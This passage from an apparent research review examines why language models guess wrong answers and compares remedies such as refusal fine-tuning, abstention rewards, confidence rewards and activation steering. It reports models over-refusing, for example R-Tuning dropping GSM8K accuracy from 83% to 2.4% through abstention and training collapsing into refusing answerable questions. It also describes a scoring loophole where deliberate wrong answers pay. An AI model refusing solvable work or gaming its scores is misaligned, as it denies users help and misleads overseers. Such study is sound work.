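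Direct comparisons inside models mostly suggest separate mechanisms. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that interventions against hallucination and against sycophancy acted through largely separate parts of Gemma-3-12B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. The researchers also tested whether each intervention alone improved its own task without disturbing the other, which they consider the decisive test. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found different internal patterns for sycophancy and refusal failures. It links sycophancy to a broad weakening of the model's independent evaluation, and refusal failures to a shift towards producing procedures.

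Sycophancy itself may not be a single tendency. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate internal directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour with little effect on the others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy and compared them in 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Differences between the situations could explain some of this separation. The modes also emerged at different stages of processing and relied on different attention circuits, which is better evidence that they are distinct.

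The answer may also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Gemma-3-12B's representations of the two were more unified than Llama-3.1-8B's. A mechanism found in one model family may therefore not exist in another.

Gao and colleagues could still reasonably reply that separate mechanisms can receive a common input, so the H-neurons could influence several behaviours that later parts of the network handle differently. The study of medical questions looked for shared attention heads, while the H-neurons are in the feed-forward layers. To support this reply, researchers would need to trace the H-neurons' effects through the network and show that they reach each behaviour by a different route. Showing that every behaviour increases at once is not enough, since unreliable recall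 could also cause most of these increases.

### Does the tendency begin in pretraining?

Gao and colleagues also argue that the H-neurons emerge in pretraining. They applied the probes trained on the six assistants, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. To make the base models answer questions, they added "Answer:" to the prompt and stopped the reply at the end of the line. The probes separated true from false answers better than chance in all six base models and scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the two Mistral models.

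The researchers then measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's weights and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so the average rank was 0.5. In Mistral-Small, the H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97, which means post-training had changed them far less than most other neurons. The averages in the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58. The difference from 0.5 is statistically significant, but it shows only that their H-neurons tended to change somewhat less than most.

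These results are good evidence that the signal exists before post-training. They are much weaker evidence that over-compliance does, because Gao and colleagues tested only detection in the base models and didn't scale the neurons to see whether behaviour changed. A base model hasn't been trained to please users. It continues text, and the natural continuation after "Answer:" is an answer, whether or not the model has learned the fact. The H-neurons may therefore indicate that the model is uncertain about its continuation rather than over-compliant. Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a base model already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names makes this plausible.

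The researchers themselves explain hallucination more as text continuation than as compliance. They argue that predicting the next word rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, so a model has to invent what it doesn't know. They cite a theorem by Kalai and colleagues in support and describe hallucination as an inevitable result of pretraining, but the theorem sets no minimum error rate for assistants.

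Gao and colleagues could still answer that a model doesn't need a user to learn compliance. Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers and many requests followed by help, and a base model may learn that pattern before any post-training. To test this, researchers could put the same false premise into a conversation and an encyclopedia article, then amplify the H-neurons in a base model as it continues each text. If amplification makes the model build on the premise more often in both, the neurons probably affect text continuation in general. If the effect appears only in the conversation, the base model has learned something closer to compliance.

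## What it takes to change the tendency, and what it costs

Developers can change how readily a model guesses without knowing where the tendency comes from. They can train it on examples of when to abstain, or reward it for abstaining. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also alter its activations while it replies. All three methods have turned some wrong answers into abstentions, but the model also gives fewer right answers, and the size of that loss depends heavily on the method.

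### Refusal examples made from the model's own answers

Refusal examples have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave an early procedure for finding those gaps. They asked a model every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on these examples. The "unsure" examples still contain the correct answer, so by Schulman's imitation argument they could teach the model to guess, though they also teach it to attach a warning.

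The researchers ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and scored the ranking out of 100, with higher scores when correct answers were nearer the top. R-Tuning's largest lead was on multiple-choice exam questions, where LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with it and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. R-Tuning scored higher in all six comparisons on the subjects used in training, but by less than one point in five of them. On other subjects it scored higher in four of six, with leads of 10 and 13 points for LLaMA-13B, but LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning on one set of factual questions (74.6 against 78.1).

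In a variant, Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions without consulting the correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure", then added the labels to the correct answers as before. This version generally scored higher. However, a model that gives the same false answer ten times counts as sure, and the method labels half the questions "unsure" regardless of how much the model knows.

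Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method in a released model. Without it, Phi-4 would almost never admit ignorance, even when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player. The developers ran the model several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it got each one right. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a refusal for each question, plus an unanswerable variant. "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about an unknown Edgar Greenwood. Phi-4 then trained on

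- the correct answer, where it had usually been right
- the refusal, where it had usually been wrong
- a refusal for every unanswerable variant.

A later stage of Phi-4's training used pairs of replies, with one marked as better. If the model sometimes got a question right, one pair ranked the correct answer above a refusal. If it sometimes got the question wrong, one pair ranked a refusal above the wrong answer. A question it got right four times in ten therefore produced both pairs, which ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. Hallucination and safety examples together made up only about 1% of the pairs in the first round and 5% in the second.

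According to the report, the training "greatly decreases hallucinations" on SimpleQA, because the model more often declines questions it would almost always get wrong. But its official score on the benchmark fell from 3.7 after the first stage of post-training to 3.0 at the end. That score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The developers illustrate the problem with an invented model that gets 6% right and 94% wrong. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the rest. Its official score drops slightly below the original 6, whereas with a penalty of one point per error, its score would rise from −88 to 0. Microsoft chose to reduce hallucinations despite the lower score, which is some evidence that developers don't always put benchmark scores first.

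The hypothetical model also loses half its right answers. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, but a user who could check them might still have wanted them. The real Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible-sounding name, even though its training included unanswerable questions about made-up people.

Search complicates the labelling because a model that lacks a fact may still be able to read it in a document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to this case. The training label is either a correct answer or a refusal, depending on what the model and its retrieved documents can supply together, so the same question can need different labels with different documents.

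### How refusal training can go wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its version of R-Tuning counted a training question as known if even one of 256 sampled answers was correct. Otherwise, it replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". All the training used CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The table gives average percentages on CRAG and three other collections, without retrieved documents.

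| | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Imitating true answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

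R-Tuning removed most of Qwen's wrong answers, but also more than half of its right ones. The model lost a far larger share of its right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the training. It solved 83.0% of them before R-Tuning and 2.4% afterward, when it abstained on 91.3%. It had learned to decline, but its refusals had little to do with which problems it could solve.

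Models trained to abstain can also fail in the more familiar way, by continuing to guess on new kinds of questions. When Llama was given retrieved documents, R-Tuning cut its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 33.1%, but on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps, it cut them only from 73.0% to 68.3%. A developer who tested only on questions like those in the training set would have missed both failures.

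Wei and colleagues also tried examples in the model's own words. They had the model reason through each question several times, then kept a line of reasoning that ended in the right answer or, for unknown facts, in "I don't know". This preserved accuracy but hardly reduced guessing. Qwen's wrong answers fell to 48.4%, and Llama's rose slightly, to 56.8%. Small choices in how developers write refusal examples can evidently make a model far too cautious or barely change its behavior.

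### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, the last row of the table, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and each reply scores +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reply with its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. If training rewards only right answers, both replies get the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Under the three-way score, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, the abstention gets −1. The model therefore learns to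 abstain on questions where its other attempts fail, without anyone having to label what it knows beforehand.

TruthRL did much better than R-Tuning. Qwen gave about as few wrong answers under either method, but almost twice as many right ones with TruthRL. Llama's wrong answers fell by 32.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The training also generalized better. On GSM8K, the model abstained on only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%. On a difficult part of CRAG, where almost no method produced a right answer, it abstained on 84.5% of the questions.

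Rewarding only right answers still produced higher accuracy than TruthRL, by ten points for Qwen and almost six for Llama. Part of that lead must be lucky guesses, since the models trained this way almost never abstained, but part may be better recall. *KARL* (2026) describes earlier research in which standard correctness rewards had the same side effect, making models more confident and less likely to abstain.

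Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows how Llama did on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
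| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Making the model more cautious removed mostly wrong answers at first, but then removed more right answers than wrong ones. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per 100 questions. The next increase removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for questions about drug doses, but not for trivia questions.

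A single reward for abstaining sets the same confidence threshold for every user, which suits a general assistant poorly. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and others in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of being right, so answering earns more than abstaining exactly when p is above t. A model that learned this well could be more cautious for a pharmacist than for a quiz team. However, the method needs users to say how much risk they accept, which they rarely do.

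*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, tries to match the reward for refusing to what the model can do. It first measures how often a model that never abstains gets each training question right, then gives a larger reward for refusing on questions that model usually fails. During training, the reward for refusing falls if the model refuses more often than expected and rises if it refuses less often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make abstentions more helpful than a bare "I don't know". Its 3-billion-parameter model earns a base reward for abstaining on an unanswerable question and more if it also gives a clarification that matches a reference. The paper reports that performance on answerable questions held up.

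### When a penalty silences the model

A penalty for errors can also go badly wrong during training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how a model can end up refusing questions it is able to answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, p its chance of being right and L the penalty for a wrong answer. An internal quantity v controls a, so that a rises with v. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes v at the rate

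a(1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the expected score for answering. The last part is an anchor of strength β, which developers commonly add to keep a model close to its starting point v₀. The whole bracket is multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has nearly stopped answering, neither the expected score nor the anchor does much to make it answer more often.

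If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would fall only for questions that aren't worth attempting. In a real model, however, the questions share parameters. When answering everything would lose points on average, training on the many losing questions can also lower v for the questions worth attempting. This looks like progress on the training curve, because the average score rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

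Che and colleagues found the effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve within ten training steps. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering eventually recovered. Larger models may behave differently, and the proofs don't fully cover an ordinary transformer. The collapse also isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues' models got fewer than half of CRAG's questions right before training, so answering every question would probably have lost points, but they kept answering many of them.

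The same paper identifies a second problem, in the formula for advantage. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong. The wrong reply's advantage is −√7 (about −2.6) whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 90%. But once the model rarely answers, training works as if the penalty were 1 and pushes the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

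### Rewarding accurate confidence

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to have the model always answer, state its confidence, and leave the decision to abstain until someone uses it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tested a reward of this kind:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model gets the highest average reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

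The exact form of the second term matters. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative with no limit on the penalty for confident errors, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrong. A model with a 40% chance of being right would average about −0.27 even if it honestly stated 40% confidence, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the squared term, the honest answer averages 0.16 and the deliberate error scores 0.

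Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. In the table, a calibration error of 0 is perfect, and separation measures how well the model's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

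| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error, other collections | Separation, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

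A model that was right 63% of the time and always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.37, the same as the second model's. The confidence reward nearly eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, calibration error still averaged 0.21. An application that showed only answers above 80% confidence would therefore let through more errors, or hide more good answers, than its designers expected. The model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

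A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. If a model is right 62% of the time and attaches "62% sure" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. One of Damani and colleagues' comparison methods, a probe trained to predict whether answers were correct, came close to this on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of only 0.10 and a separation of 0.55. Developers can create the same problem in words by training a model to output "I may be wrong" so often that the phrase carries no information. Kang and colleagues' model, trained on randomly placed abstentions, used "I don't know" in a similar way.

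The reward has other drawbacks. The model wrote 249 tokens per answer on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness, because it also discussed its uncertainty. Without that discussion it wrote 113 tokens, but its calibration error rose to 0.09. In a separate experiment on mathematics, briefly fine-tuning the model on written examples before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning overwrote some of the model's knowledge.

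With this method, the model still answers everything, so its tendency to guess is no lower, but it states how confident it is in each answer. "3 July, 1% confident" is a guess at a birthday, but it hardly presents a falsehood as true. Whether users are better off depends on whether they see the number and take it seriously.

### Changing the model while it runs

A developer can change a model's activations without new training data by finding neurons or directions associated with guessing, then weakening or strengthening them as the model writes. The change takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, but it requires access to the model's weights.

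This kind of intervention is also imprecise. Gao and colleagues, who identified the H-neurons, say that suppressing them is not enough on its own. They found that switching the neurons off lowers compliance by only two or three percentage points. Stronger interventions have more effect but also do more damage. Brzezinka's steering made Gemma-4-12B refuse questions about famous athletes too, and Nguyen's steering towards truthfulness made a model worse at recall.

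The familiarity threshold described earlier explains the pattern. A constant push in one direction moves the model towards abstaining by a similar amount on every question. It doesn't make the model better at distinguishing a minor author whose papers it can name from one whose papers it doesn't know. A system could use a probe to decide when to intervene, but it would be only as good as the probe. For now, run-time changes are more useful for studying what drives guessing than for fixing it.

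### Does this count as better data?

Training data alone can reduce guessing if it includes examples of refusing questions the model can't answer, as Phi-4 shows. The claim that data alone cannot reduce guessing is much stronger when it is limited to factual data, and Wei and colleagues' table is some of the best evidence for it. All the training in that table drew on the same collection of questions and true answers, but whether guessing rose or fell depended on how the training used them. When the models imitated the answers, their abstentions fell from about 15% to zero. When TruthRL scored the models' own attempts against the answers, abstentions rose to 48.5% for Llama and 68.5% for Qwen.

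The first of those results includes a comparison with the same model before it trained on true answers, which Kang and colleagues' experiments lacked. It suggests that premise 4 is too mild for fine-tuning, where true answers can not only fail to reduce guessing but make it worse. However, the models had already learned to abstain sometimes, and then trained on examples that included no abstentions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model hasn't already learned to abstain.

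Whether an "I don't know" example is correct depends on the model being trained, whereas a fact such as a birthplace can be looked up once and used for every model. The example goes out of date as soon as a new version of the model learns the fact, and this can happen even during a single training run. Wei and colleagues tried adding a reward for abstaining on questions they had marked as unknown beforehand, and the average net score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed, which is plausible, although the drop is small.

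A developer therefore has to make this data from the model's own behaviour and renew it as the model changes. No fixed corpus of facts can replace it, however large or clean. The developer still needs facts as an answer key, to tell confident errors from knowledge. Reinforcement learning keeps the data current automatically, because the model keeps producing new answers to be scored. It works best for questions with short, checkable answers, but many of the questions people ask don't have them.

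The Phi-4 report divides the work in the same way. Its goal for pretraining was to pack as much information as possible into the model "rather than to teach it its own limitations", which it left to post-training.

### A test that separates the remedies

Most published comparisons record only how many answers were right and wrong, so readers can't tell whether a remedy changed what a model knows or when it answers. A better experiment would start with one model and make four versions of it: one unchanged, one with abstention training, one with extra facts, and one with both. The extra facts should be about invented people, so that the researchers control which facts each version is trained on. The test should include some questions about facts that no version was trained on.

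Each version would answer the questions twice. In one run, the prompt would tell it to guess if unsure, to show how much it can recall. In the other, it could abstain, and the researchers would count how many questions about unseen facts it tries to answer. The table shows the results predicted from the five premises, using the invented numbers from the formula near the start and assuming that extra facts raise the share of known answers from 60% to 80%.

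| | Right when told to guess | Unseen facts answered when free to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | 90% |
| Abstention training | 61% | 20% |
| Extra facts | 78% | 90% |
| Both | 78% | 20% |

In the first two rows, the model's knowledge stays the same while its guessing changes. If abstention training also lowered the numbers in the first column, it would have damaged recall, and some right answers would be missing because the model had lost the knowledge rather than because it declined to guess. The researchers should also count how often each version declines questions that it answers correctly when told to guess, which measures over-refusal directly.

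Comparing the first row with the third, or the second with the fourth, shows the effect of extra facts. If they cut the 90% substantially, premise 4 is wrong and factual data alone can reduce guessing. If they raise it, they are making the model more likely to answer questions about people who are only partly covered in its training data. To hold guessing fixed, the researchers could adjust the penalty stated in the prompt until both versions answered the same share of questions about unseen facts. Any remaining difference in wrong answers would come from knowledge. The last row matters most to developers, because if the 20% rose when new facts were added, they would have to repeat the abstention training after every large update.

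Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. Wei and colleagues changed abstention in two models, but the results above don't include a run in which the trained models had to guess, so Qwen's four-point loss could reflect withheld guesses or damaged recall. The Phi-4 developers instead varied the pretraining text. A mixture with ordinary web pages scored about ten points higher on TriviaQA than one that relied on synthetic text, which confirms that the choice of text affects what a model can recall. They reported accuracy but not how often each version abstained.

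Developers' claims about their newest models have a similar gap. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to disclose limitations and blockers honestly. Terra operates desktop software, so the statement may refer to admitting that it couldn't finish a task. It doesn't show that the model declines to invent a birthday. Independent scores measure this more directly, but a hallucination rate as low as Gemini 4 Argon's on AA-Omniscience could partly reflect over-refusal. Telling Argon to guess on the questions it declined would show how many it could have got right.
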